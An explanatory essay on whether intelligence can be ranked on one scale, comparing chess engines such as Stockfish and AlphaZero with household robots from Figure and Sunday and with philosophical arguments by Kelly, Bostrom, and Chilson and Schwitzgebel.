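# Chess Machines, Household Robots and the Idea of Intelligence as a Single Number

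## What would it mean to rank minds on a single scale?

People often speak of intelligence as a quantity, saying that a dog has more of it than a goldfish, a person has more than a dog, and some future computer may have more than any person. This assumes a single scale on which, for any two minds, either one is more intelligent or they are equal. Chess programs are hard to place on such a scale. Stockfish, a program that runs on an ordinary laptop, plays chess better than any human but cannot do household tasks such as clearing a table.

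Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that no single scale exists. Psychologists who study mental tests go on reporting single scores all the same, and so do many AI researchers. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "intelligence is one number" can mean at least four things:

- The factor claim: people differ from one another in mental ability mainly along one statistical factor.
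- The ladder claim: all minds, from mouse to human to machine, stand on one ladder.
- The formula claim: some formula gives every agent (anything that perceives and acts) an overall score.
- The learning claim: there is one general capacity to learn many different domains.

Stockfish looks like trouble for the ladder claim. It has no bearing at all on how human test scores correlate.

### Narrow AI, general intelligence and dominance

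A narrow AI, such as a spam filter, does one task or a small family of tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, and says that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall. The definition in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) adds that narrow systems lack transfer, meaning that what they learn on one task does not help them with another.

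A narrow AI system can still be strong at its task. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate AI systems separately on performance and generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises their scheme, in which the Go program AlphaGo is a "Virtuoso Narrow AI", at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) gives a version of the scheme that places Stockfish one level higher, among narrow systems that outperform every human.

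General intelligence is the ability to handle, or learn to handle, a wide range of tasks. A new waiter shows it by learning to use the till and calming an angry customer. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of several definitions of the machine version, artificial general intelligence or AGI. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can do essentially any job that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book defines AGI as being able to solve many kinds of complex problem in many different settings, and to learn to deal with problems that were unknown when the system was made. This definition doesn't mention a human standard.

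How should two minds compare when each does many tasks? School marks are a simple model.

| Pupil | Maths | French | Woodwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Ben | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Cleo | 10 | 4 | 6 |

Ana does at least as well as Ben in every subject and better in two, so Ana dominates Ben. In symbols, if A scores a₁, …, aₙ on n tasks and B scores b₁, …, bₙ, then A dominates B when aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every task i and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one. Neither Ana nor Cleo dominates the other, since Cleo is better at maths and Ana at French. A ranking that uses dominance alone therefore puts Ana above Ben and leaves Cleo unranked. This is a partial order, a ranking that doesn't order every pair. Height, by contrast, puts people on a single scale, because of any two people, either one is taller or they are the same height.

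To place Cleo in the ranking, the school must decide how much weight to give each subject. With equal weights, the totals are 21 for Ana, 20 for Cleo and 18 for Ben. If maths counts double, Cleo leads Ana by 30 to 29. Ana stays ahead of Ben whatever the weights, as long as every subject counts for something.

Some definitions of very capable AI rely on dominance. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) requires a superhuman AGI to outperform a human player in at least one game and fall behind in none. Human experts must also not judge its strategy below average in any game, because it is unclear what "superhuman" would mean in games without a clear winner.

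Comparing minds does not require ranking them. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, proposed structured descriptions of strengths and weaknesses under various conditions, like those in the more useful consumer reports. Burnell and colleagues propose a similar profile for AI systems. It covers ten faculties, including perception, memory and reasoning, and gives the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms on each.

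### How the four claims come apart

The claim that there is a general factor of intelligence, g, is about differences between people. People who do well on verbal tests also tend to do well on spatial and numerical ones. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold, and g is the statistical factor that summarises it. Borsboom and Dolan (2006) argue in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation* that g is a variable on which people differ, which does not make it a mechanism inside anyone's head. They compare it with birth weight, which is not an organ in the body, even though differences in birth weight may help to cause differences in health and athletic ability. They also quote the psychologist Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, who held that one could in theory study intelligence in a single person but could never have discovered g that way.

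Borsboom and Dolan were responding to Satoshi Kanazawa, who in 2004 had presented g as an evolved mechanism for dealing with novel problems, such as crossing a flooded river. They argued that even if this mechanism existed, it would not be g. In the terms used here, Kanazawa had treated evidence for the factor claim as evidence for a version of the learning claim.

Two theories show how the factor claim could be true and the learning claim false. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) describes a mutualism model, in which a mind consists of many separate abilities whose upper limits are unrelated. Each ability grows partly by itself and partly with help from the others, as language and thinking help each other. By adulthood, test scores correlate positively. If every ability helps every other equally, the correlations are exactly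 those that a single common factor influencing every test equally would produce, although the model contains no common cause.

Process overlap theory explains the same pattern differently. In this theory, each test draws on a mixture of mental processes, some specific to words or shapes and some more general, such as those that control attention. Any two tests share some of these processes. Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2019) write in *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* that, on this theory, there is no general cognitive ability, and g is an index of the overlap.

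An all-purpose capacity to learn could exist without producing a common factor in people's test scores. If everyone had exactly the same capacity, it could not cause some people to score higher than others across different tests.

The factor claim does not imply the ladder claim either. A factor that ranks people by their results on human tests does not place a bat above or below an octopus. There could also be a ladder without the factor. If the number of tasks a mind can master determined its rung, everyone would have a rung even if people's verbal and spatial scores were uncorrelated.

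The formula claim is easy to satisfy if any formula will do. Van der Maas and colleagues distinguish two ways a number can summarise many measurements. A set of thermometers yields a common factor because temperature drives all the readings. An economic index summarises the state of many companies but causes none of their success. A formula for intelligence could be an index of this kind, and there could be many such formulas, as there were two for Ana and Cleo, each producing its own ordering. The ladder claim is stronger because it requires one ordering to be the right one. A high score also need not come from a general capacity to learn. A box containing a thousand narrow programs, one for each task in the formula, would get full marks without learning anything.

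Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure an agent by the rewards it earns across many environments. An environment might be a video game, with points as the reward. This gives each agent a number, so if A outscores B and B outscores C, then A outscores C. An ordering without a formula is harder to picture, but *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) gives a mathematical example. It compares agents in pairs, without scoring them. Each environment counts as a vote for whichever agent earns more reward in it, and a rule uses the votes to decide which agent ranks higher.

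With finitely many environments, Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about elections, implies that any rule for comparing agents that meets two modest conditions of fairness must depend on one environment alone. That would be a poor test of intelligence, because an agent that blindly replayed another's moves would do exactly as well as the original in that environment. With infinitely many environments, mathematicians can prove that better rules exist, and that their verdicts are consistent in the same way as comparisons between numbers, but it is impossible to exhibit a concrete one. If one of these rules were the correct measure of intelligence, minds could be ranked on a single scale, but nobody could write down the formula for it.

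Finally, minds can have a general capacity to learn even if they can't all be ranked on a single scale. Two apprentices might both be able to learn any trade, with one quicker at languages and the other at tools. Ranking by dominance would then place neither above the other.

### Order and distance

Even a complete ranking of minds would not show how far apart they are. Measurement theorists call a scale that gives only order an ordinal scale. S. S. Stevens, the psychologist whose classification of scales became standard, named the hardness of minerals as the classic example. He also listed scales of intelligence in the passage that Open Measure's *Ordinal Scale (Dictionary Entry)* reproduces. On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal differences. *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal Nor Interval* uses the usual example of temperature, where one degree is the same step anywhere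 on the thermometer.

Ranks can be misleading, as mineral hardness shows. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which scratches which. The Vickers test presses a point into the material and measures its resistance. *From Ordinality to Quantity* compares the two and finds that the first four Mohs ranks all fall between 0 and 500 on the Vickers scale, while near the top a difference of one rank corresponds to about 500.

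Two people can rank minds in the same order and still disagree about how far apart to place them. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, describes two drawings of the scale of intelligence. The everyday one runs from the village idiot to Einstein. The one he prefers puts mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end, with a long empty stretch to the right for possible machines. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the second drawing at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein belonged far out to the right.

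Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* illustrates Hofstadter's side of the argument with invented "Zoological IQ" scores of 10 for a mouse, 20 for a chimp, 50 for the village idiot, 100 for an average person and 200 for Einstein. Most of this scale lies within the human range. Real measurements do not settle the matter by themselves. The encephalization quotient, which relates brain size to body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimp is larger than the step from chimp to human as a ratio (five against three) but smaller as a difference (two against five).

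The spacing matters for AI forecasts. If Yudkowsky's drawing is right, a machine that reached chimp level in 2030 might reach the level of the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day. If the gap between the average person and Einstein is wider, crossing it could take decades. Katja Grace, who has studied the history of AI progress, found that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best, which is some evidence for the wider spacing.

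Talk of an "intelligence explosion" also depends on the distances between levels of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that a curve of exponentially growing intelligence needs an ordering of intelligence on its vertical axis. An ordering alone isn't enough to make the curve exponential, because levels 1, 2, 4 and 8 can be relabeled 1, 2, 3 and 4 without changing their order, which turns the curve into a straight line.

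### The ladder in Kurzweil and Bostrom

The ladder claim has been most influential in writing about the future of AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call it the linear model. On this model, all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent, and AI climbs from narrow systems below us, through general intelligence at about our level, to superintelligence above us. They find this model in Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), two of the most widely read books on the subject.

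Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, describes narrow AI as performing specific functions "at human levels or better". He sees progress as increasing breadth. As engineers refine and combine their methods, he writes, "narrow AI will continue to become less narrow", with wider domains and more flexible performance, until its abilities resemble ours.

Bostrom, a philosopher, sets out the levels more explicitly. He wrote that the best AI of 2014 was "far below the human baseline on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". A later machine might roughly match one human being. The next level is parity with the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and "strong superintelligence" vastly exceeds that. Bostrom acknowledges that specialists at the lower levels can still beat us, as calculators do at arithmetic, chess programs at chess and bats at interpreting sonar. But he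 thinks a machine with enough general intelligence to replace humans across the board would raise profound new issues.

Both writers therefore place an unbeatable chess program below an ordinary person. Neither dominates the other, since the program wins at chess and the person wins at nearly everything else, so this ranking has to count breadth for more than peak skill. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject any such overall weighting as arbitrary. But in his sentence about the AI of 2014, Bostrom claims only that every reasonable metric agrees about one pair, which is compatible with a partial order and doesn't require ranking all minds on a single scale.

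Ranking a superintelligence above humans also requires less than a single scale for all minds. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which is close to dominance, meaning at least equal performance in every domain and better performance in some. I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" of 1965, an earlier version of the idea, would far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being.

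Of the levels of machine intelligence, parity with humans depends most on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare it to the three-quarter mark on a mountain, which every hiker who reaches the summit has passed, though not necessarily by the same path. On the linear model, a machine on its way to superintelligence must likewise pass a point at which it equals a human being overall, even if it is far better than us at some tasks and far worse at others. To say where that point lies, someone has to decide how much skill at chess counts relative to skill at clearing tables.

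## How well do machines now play chess and do household work?

### Chess as a test of intellect

The founders of AI research regarded chess as thinking in a pure form. In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, said that with a successful chess machine "one would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Chess was also convenient because, as the mathematician Claude Shannon had pointed out in 1950, its moves and goal are sharply defined and the game is neither trivial nor too difficult for a machine. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later gave a less flattering explanation, that researchers of that time identified intelligence with "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging" and so left out things any four-year-old can do, such as telling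 a cup from a chair.

If chess drew on the core of the intellect, a machine that mastered it should also have been able to do many other things. Hofstadter drew this conclusion in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), guessing that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone, and that any program able to do so would have general intelligence.

Deep Blue proved him wrong in May 1997, when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ over six games. Its special-purpose chips examined up to 200 million positions a second, and its designers had worked out with grandmasters how it should evaluate positions. It could do nothing except play chess, and a member of IBM's team had to move the pieces for it.

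AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in December 2017, was given only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. After about four hours on thousands of specialised processors, it had overtaken Stockfish, then as now one of the strongest chess programs. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Critics objected that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish, so DeepMind ran a 1,000-game match, in which AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. DeepMind also used the same learning method to master Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but trained a separate network for each game.

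Engines have improved a great deal since then. Under chess's Elo rating system, a player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game, with a draw worth half a point. Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882 is the highest rating any human has reached. Lists that rate engines by their games against one another put Stockfish above 3600. Humans and engines rarely play each other, so the 700-point difference is only a rough guide, but taken at face value it means Carlsen at his best would score fewer than two points in a hundred games.

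### How an engine chooses a move

A chess engine starts by listing the legal moves in the current position, typically about 35. For each move, it works out the resulting position and lists the opponent's replies, then repeats the process to build a tree of possible continuations. It can't follow every line to the end, because there are about 10^120 possible games by Shannon's estimate, so it stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. A very simple one adds up the values of White's pieces and subtracts those of Black's, counting 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight and 9 for a queen. Better ones also include factors such as king safety.

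The engine then works backwards through the tree, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself. If V(s) is the value of position s to White, and s′ stands for any position one move later, then:

- V(s) = the largest V(s′), when White is to move;
- V(s) = the smallest V(s′), when Black is to move;
- V(s) = the evaluation function's number, where the search stops.

Suppose White can play A or B. Black has two replies to A, leading to positions worth +1 and +3 to White. Black will choose the one worth +1, so A is worth +1. The engine then finds that one of Black's replies to B leads to a position worth −2. It can reject B without checking Black's other replies, because they cannot raise B's value. This shortcut is called alpha–beta pruning. With 35 moves in each position, a search six moves deep (three by each side) has about 1.8 billion end positions. If the engine always examines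 the best moves first, pruning reduces this to about 86,000.

AlphaZero searched far more selectively than Stockfish. In their 2017 match, it examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. For each position, AlphaZero's neural network assigned a probability to every legal move and estimated the final result. The search concentrated on the moves with high probabilities. Training adjusted the network so that its estimates came closer to the actual results of its games, and its probabilities came closer to the moves that the search had preferred. Stockfish's developers borrowed part of this approach in 2020, when they began using a small neural network to evaluate positions inside a fast tree search.

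All these methods rely on features of chess that most tasks lack. The rules are fixed and short. Both players see the whole board, so the engine always starts from the true position. The program can also simulate the game perfectly, because a bishop in the computer's memory moves exactly as a bishop does on the board. The rules determine who has won, so a program can grade its own practice games, and it can play as many as its processors allow. AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games.

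### Moravec's observation

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers do as well as adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to make them perceive and move about as well as a one-year-old child. This contrast later became known as Moravec's paradox. Brooks and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made similar observations in the same decade.

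Moravec explained the pattern by evolution. Natural selection has been improving animals' perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The older a skill is, the more refined it should be and the less conscious effort it should take. Engineers should therefore have the most trouble reproducing the human skills that feel effortless. Moravec called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", and it seems hard only because people are new to it.

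Minsky's remark that "we're least aware of what our minds do best" suggests why this mattered so much to programmers of the time, who wrote their programs' rules by hand. A grandmaster can explain why a knight belongs in the centre, but nobody can say how they recognise a face or keep their balance. Being unable to explain a skill is less of an obstacle once programs can learn from examples.

The paradox does not reliably predict which tasks will be hard for machines. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calls it "a statement about what the AI community finds it worthwhile to work on". Some tasks, such as telling whether a room is dark, are easy for both people and machines, and others, such as predicting share prices, are hard for both. Nobody cites these as evidence for or against the paradox, so its examples are a selected sample. The age of a skill is also an unreliable guide to how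 hard it will be to automate. Phones now recognise faces many times a day, although the ability is ancient, and programmers struggled for half a century with language, which is recent by evolutionary standards. Moravec's book argued that the gap would close within fifty years, with machines matching people in perception and movement as well as reasoning.

He was still right about the order of events, at least for chess and housework. The demands of housework help explain that order.

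### What makes a towel hard to fold

To fold a towel from a full basket, a robot has to find an edge in the heap, grip a single layer of cloth, lift it clear, find the corners, bring them together and put the towel down without unfolding it. Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, lists some of the skills involved in *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*, including tracing an edge with a thumb, pinching corners and untangling towels before folding them.

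Much of the difficulty comes from physical contact. Whether a towel stays in a robot's fingers or slips out depends on friction, pressure and the thickness of the cloth, and small differences change the outcome. Simulators can predict contact only roughly, so a plan that works in one may fail on a real table.

Soft objects are also hard to describe. A chess position is a list of 64 squares, each either empty or holding one of twelve kinds of piece, plus a few details such as whose turn it is. Six numbers give the position and orientation of a rigid box, but describing the shape of a crumpled towel takes far more because every crease adds detail. Figure considers explicit models of highly deformable items unreliable, and its system instead turns camera images and verbal instructions directly into movements.

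Cloth also hides parts of itself. The corner that a robot needs may be underneath the heap, and the cameras can't show it until something moves. Sunday, an American company whose household robot is called Memo, makes this point about laundry in general in its *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), adding that garments rarely appear in the same state twice. Socks present the same problem and also place conflicting demands on the hand. Sunday notes that balling up a pair takes both delicate pinches and forceful stretching.

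Robots might overcome all this by learning from examples, if they had enough. Language models learned from the text of the internet, but no one had recorded people's hand movements on that scale. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) explains that robot data are expensive and scarce, and come from different machines doing different tasks. Practice is also slow. Memo takes 2 minutes 19 seconds on average to fold a garment. At that speed, one robot working day and night would need about 194 years to make as many attempts as AlphaZero played games in nine hours. A thousand robots could do it in ten weeks, but someone would have to build them and keep crumpling the garments between attempts.

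A robot that folds well in one place may fail in another. *π0.5* (2025), from the robotics AI company Physical Intelligence, identifies this as the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. Every home has different objects in different places. Industrial laundries are more uniform. According to Nikitas (2026), in *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια*, the French company Gobano Robotics reports a 99.5% success rate at folding towels in this setting, with a robot that worked for 18 hours without human help.

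### Household robots in late 2026

In September 2026 Figure tested its robots in homes they had never entered. The company's chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced on X that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots worked there "without any new training". An AI model called Helix 2.5 controlled the robot, a 173 cm tall humanoid called Figure 03.

The test consisted of three chores, with 140 trials of each. 박정환 (2026) gives the rules in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*. The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, fold four towels and put them into a basket, or make a bed with two pillows and a duvet. There was no partial credit, so a towel folded but left outside the basket counted as a failure. A trial also failed if a person had to step in for safety. Time limits included one minute per toy and three minutes per towel.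 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind.

Figure ran the same trials with a second model. This model had the same design and the same training on the three chores, but Figure had not first trained it on Index, the company's collection of recordings of human activity.

| Chore | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
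| Tidying toys | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Making a bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure reports the last result as 9%, although the counts work out at 8.3%. Either way, this is good evidence that recordings of people help a robot to work in unfamiliar homes, because nothing else differed between the two models. More than 90,000 people now contribute recordings each week, and Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, puts the inflow at about 35 minutes of activity every second, equivalent to 2,100 people recording around the clock.

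Figure calls the result "zero-shot", meaning that the robot succeeded without training in those homes or on those objects. Figure had trained it on each chore elsewhere, however, and had adapted the model separately for each one, so making beds and folding towels used different versions of the model.

The strict scoring makes the robot look clumsier than it was. If its success with each towel were independent, a 62% chance of finishing all four would mean about an 89% chance with each. On the same assumption, a 40% chance of finishing all 14 toys would mean about a 94% chance with each. But a household needs the whole job done, and most adults would manage any of these chores in a stranger's home almost every time. The robot was also slow, taking more than five minutes to finish four towels in one demonstration, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

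Tony Zhao, chief executive of the rival company Sunday, replied that useful work takes both generalization and reliability, and that a robot that fails nearly half the time has only the first. Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoid robots, argued from the numbers that Figure's method of learning by imitation does not generalize at all. 极客公园, which reports both criticisms, comments that such a verdict would have seemed too harsh a few years ago, but that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 is changing what some people in the field expect of generalization. It also remarks that the 30 homes looked rather like well-lit show flats. Ensslen's standard still seems too strict, because a model whose success rate rises from 8% to 56% in places it has never seen has carried something over from its training, even if not enough to be relied on for housework.

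Sunday has concentrated on one chore, folding laundry. In tests it published in July 2026, its robot Memo folded and stacked 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) in unfamiliar settings. The garments ranged from T-shirts to blouses but did not include socks or underwear. Blouses had the lowest success rate (18 of 19). Sunday set the scoring rules in advance, and two people checked each attempt.

These percentages are not comparable with Figure's, because each of Sunday's attempts involved one garment and each of Figure's towel trials involved four towels. If attempts are again assumed to be independent, a 99.1% success rate per garment would mean a 96% chance of folding four in a row and about an 87% chance of folding a basket of fifteen. The 96% is still well above Figure's 62%, but Figure's robot also had to carry each towel to a basket, and the fabrics and rules differed.

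Sunday's own comparison again shows how much performance depends on experience from outside the laboratory. A version of its model without prior training on human recordings succeeded in 96% of trials in the environments where it had practised, but in 14% elsewhere. A version trained on the full set of recordings succeeded in every trial in both settings. Each rate comes from only 50 trials, but the 82-point drop is far too large to be chance.

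Memo has since started working in people's homes, as Sunday's website confirms. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports the first results, which came out on 4 December 2026. Over several weeks in 20 homes, Memo carried out 121 folding missions with 1,860 garments and had no hardware failures. It operated without remote control for 99.8% of its working time.

This last figure shows how little help Memo received. A robot could score 100% while crumpling every shirt, as long as nobody took control of it. If Memo worked at the speed Sunday measured in July, 1,860 garments would take about 72 hours, and 0.2% of that is less than nine minutes. The average intervention lasted less than three minutes, so there would have been at least three. The families presumably would have noticed if Memo had folded much worse than in July, but the figure doesn't show what share of garments it folded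 properly in their homes.

Folding is also a small part of running a home. Sunday's model is learning to vacuum, tidy toys, fasten zips and make coffee, but the company says it has not yet tested these skills to the same standard. It expects uneven progress and defends its priorities by arguing that a robot that does everything with 60% reliability may be less useful than one that does a few valuable things dependably.

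### Systems that do both

Chess engines and household robots have so far been separate machines. Stockfish cannot take in a camera image or move an arm, and whether to count it as failing at folding laundry or as not attempting it is a scoring decision. Helix 2.5 and Sunday's model turn images into movements, and their published tests consist of chores. Some manufacturers sell chess robots, in which an engine picks the move and an arm carries it out, but moving rigid pieces between marked squares is much easier for an arm than handling laundry.

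Language models are better candidates, because the same model can write a chess move and issue commands to a robot. They were weak at chess for a long time. In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, held a knockout tournament for eight general-purpose language models. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4, but the games were full of blunders, and Carlsen, who was commentating, judged both to be of amateur strength. Current models are several generations newer, so this result is weak evidence of how well they play now.

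The weakness did not come from the type of neural network. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on 10 million games annotated with Stockfish's evaluations. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans without searching ahead. Like AlphaZero, it was a specialist and could not hold a conversation.

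Language models have most recently surprised people by controlling robots. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, on 3 September 2026. Within two weeks, an employee had connected it to a robot arm that cost about $150 and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, calls the results after five iterations astonishingly good.

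Simple trials give a better idea of Astra's limits. It put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). The block will drop into the bowl from anywhere above it, but the puzzle piece has to meet the edge of the slot at the right place and with the right force, which is the problem of contact again. Astra chose where the gripper should go, and a conventional program worked out the joint angles. When someone had Astra control a four-legged robot directly, which required 50 commands a second, it was too slow and lasted five seconds. A walking robot falls over if its commands come too slowly, whereas a chess player can think for minutes without the position changing.

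Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested Astra on a two-armed robot for Toloka, a company that sells training data for AI. When Astra steered the arms using camera images, it succeeded in 90% of trials on the harder of two object-selection tests, against 30% for conventional control software. When it instead chose ready-made movements by their descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of trials on the easier test. Language models may therefore be better at controlling robots when they can watch what is happening and correct themselves. At about $5 per attempt, though, this method would be expensive for household chores.

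A more demanding test appeared in November. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gives language models control of a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times and keeps only the notes and code it has written. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. The benchmark measures both whether a model can do a physical task and how well it learns from a little experience. Because the robot is simulated, good results would not show how well the same model would handle real cloth and friction.

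A language model can win at chess without being good at it. OpenAI advertises Astra as able to do anything a person can do on a computer, which would include opening Stockfish and copying its moves. If such a system were also connected to a robot arm, it could beat Carlsen and put a block in a bowl. All the chess skill would come from Stockfish, however, and the system would still have trouble with the puzzle piece.

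## Does uneven ability refute a single ranking?

People often rank things that are good in some ways and bad in others, so a chess program that is unbeatable but cannot fold a towel does not by itself prove that intelligence has no single scale. An argument from uneven ability needs a further premise, and two recent versions use different ones.

### Kelly's animals

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, published *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* in 2017 and keeps it on his blog, The Technium. He was responding to predictions that AI would become smarter than people and take over. In his view, such predictions treat intelligence like loudness, which rises from a small animal to a genius and can then go on rising. His argument against this picture has five steps:

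1. If intelligence were a single dimension, we could put animals as different as a squirrel, an octopus, a gorilla and a blue whale in the right order.
2. There is no scientific evidence of such a line, only many different measures of many kinds of thinking.
3. So intelligence is not a single dimension.
4. "Smarter than humans" has a meaning only if intelligence is a single dimension.
5. So "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

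Kelly adds examples of tasks that humans are not the best at. By his account, a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, and a search engine can memorise every word on six billion web pages. A calculator is better than we are at arithmetic. All three are much worse than we are at other things.

He also draws a parallel with evolution. People used to picture species on a ladder with humans at the top, but biologists now draw a branching tree, and every living species has behind it the same three billion years of successful reproduction. Kelly concludes that there is no ladder of intelligence either. But species that have been evolving for equally long can still be ranked by weight, so their equal evolutionary history doesn't rule out ranking them by intelligence. A commentary in The New Atlantis that sides with Kelly argues that it makes little sense to ask whether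 a dog, a crow or a chimp is more intelligent, because all three are equally well adapted to their niches. But if intelligence meant being well adapted, the three would tie on a single scale.

The second step covers only what researchers had found by 2017, and Kelly concedes that someone might yet discover a universal metric. The fourth step is even weaker. Health has many dimensions, such as strong bones and a sound heart, but a doctor can still say a marathon runner is healthier than a patient in intensive care.

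### Savant systems and strange intelligence

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) calls language models "savant systems", meaning that they combine extreme capabilities with significant deficits. For example, a chatbot can write a ten-page paper in seconds but may make up some of the facts in it. Chess programs do not belong in this category. She calls their intelligence "calculator-like" because it works in one domain, whereas a chatbot can connect material from many subjects and respond to new situations.

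Schneider argues that AI could become superintelligent without ever matching a normal human across cognitive tasks. Engineers might repair a chatbot's weaknesses one by one, but it would still write far faster than any person. They would have to slow it down to make it match a human, and she sees no reason why they would do that just to satisfy a definition.

A single scale could survive this argument, because a machine quite unlike us could still match us overall on its way up, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel recognise. They therefore make a stronger claim:

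1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.
2. A system can do well with some goals and environments and badly with others.
3. To put every system on one scale, someone has to sort goals and environments into types and decide how much each type counts.
4. No way of doing this is uniquely right, and equally plausible ways give very different results.
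5. So any single scale of intelligence is arbitrary.

They illustrate the fourth step with a system that gets an intelligence level of 3.56 from "Model X". They argue that there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different number. They also think that people's usual lists of tasks favour people. Humans can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and most human plans would fail in the deep sea or the middle of the sky, but few tests of general intelligence include such things.

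Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a mind "familiar" to the degree that it thinks as we do and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and they consider AI the strangest we have met. Strange minds make mistakes that people would not. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier (a program that labels pictures) mislabels it. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers respond consistently to features of the image that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer this explanation to the critics' view that such errors prove the program understands nothing. Humans also fall for optical illusions, and we don't conclude from this that humans lack general intelligence.

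Only the second step of this argument is about uneven ability, and hardly anyone would deny that step. The fourth step is the controversial one, and a small example makes it easier to assess.

### An engine, an adult and a child

Suppose that a chess engine, an adult and a child take two tests, each marked out of 100. The marks are invented.

| | Chess | Laundry |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | 100 | 0 |
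| Adult | 20 | 95 |
| Child | 10 | 60 |

Let w be chess's share of the total weight, so that laundry gets 1 − w. The overall scores are:

- engine: 100w
- adult: 20w + 95(1 − w) = 95 − 75w
- child: 10w + 60(1 − w) = 60 − 50w

If w is the weight on chess, the engine outranks the adult when 100w is greater than 95 − 75w. This requires w to be more than 95/175, or about 54%. The engine outranks the child when 100w is greater than 60 − 50w, which requires w to be more than 40%. The adult outranks the child at every weighting because the adult is better at both tasks.

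| Weight on chess | Order, from the top |
|---|---|
| Below 40% | Adult, child, engine |
| Between 40% and 54% | Adult, engine, child |
| Above 54% | Engine, adult, child |

The same kind of reversal is possible for any two agents that are each better than the other at some task. Either one comes out ahead if a task it does better gets nearly all the weight. Uneven ability therefore rules out a ranking of all minds that holds under every weighting.

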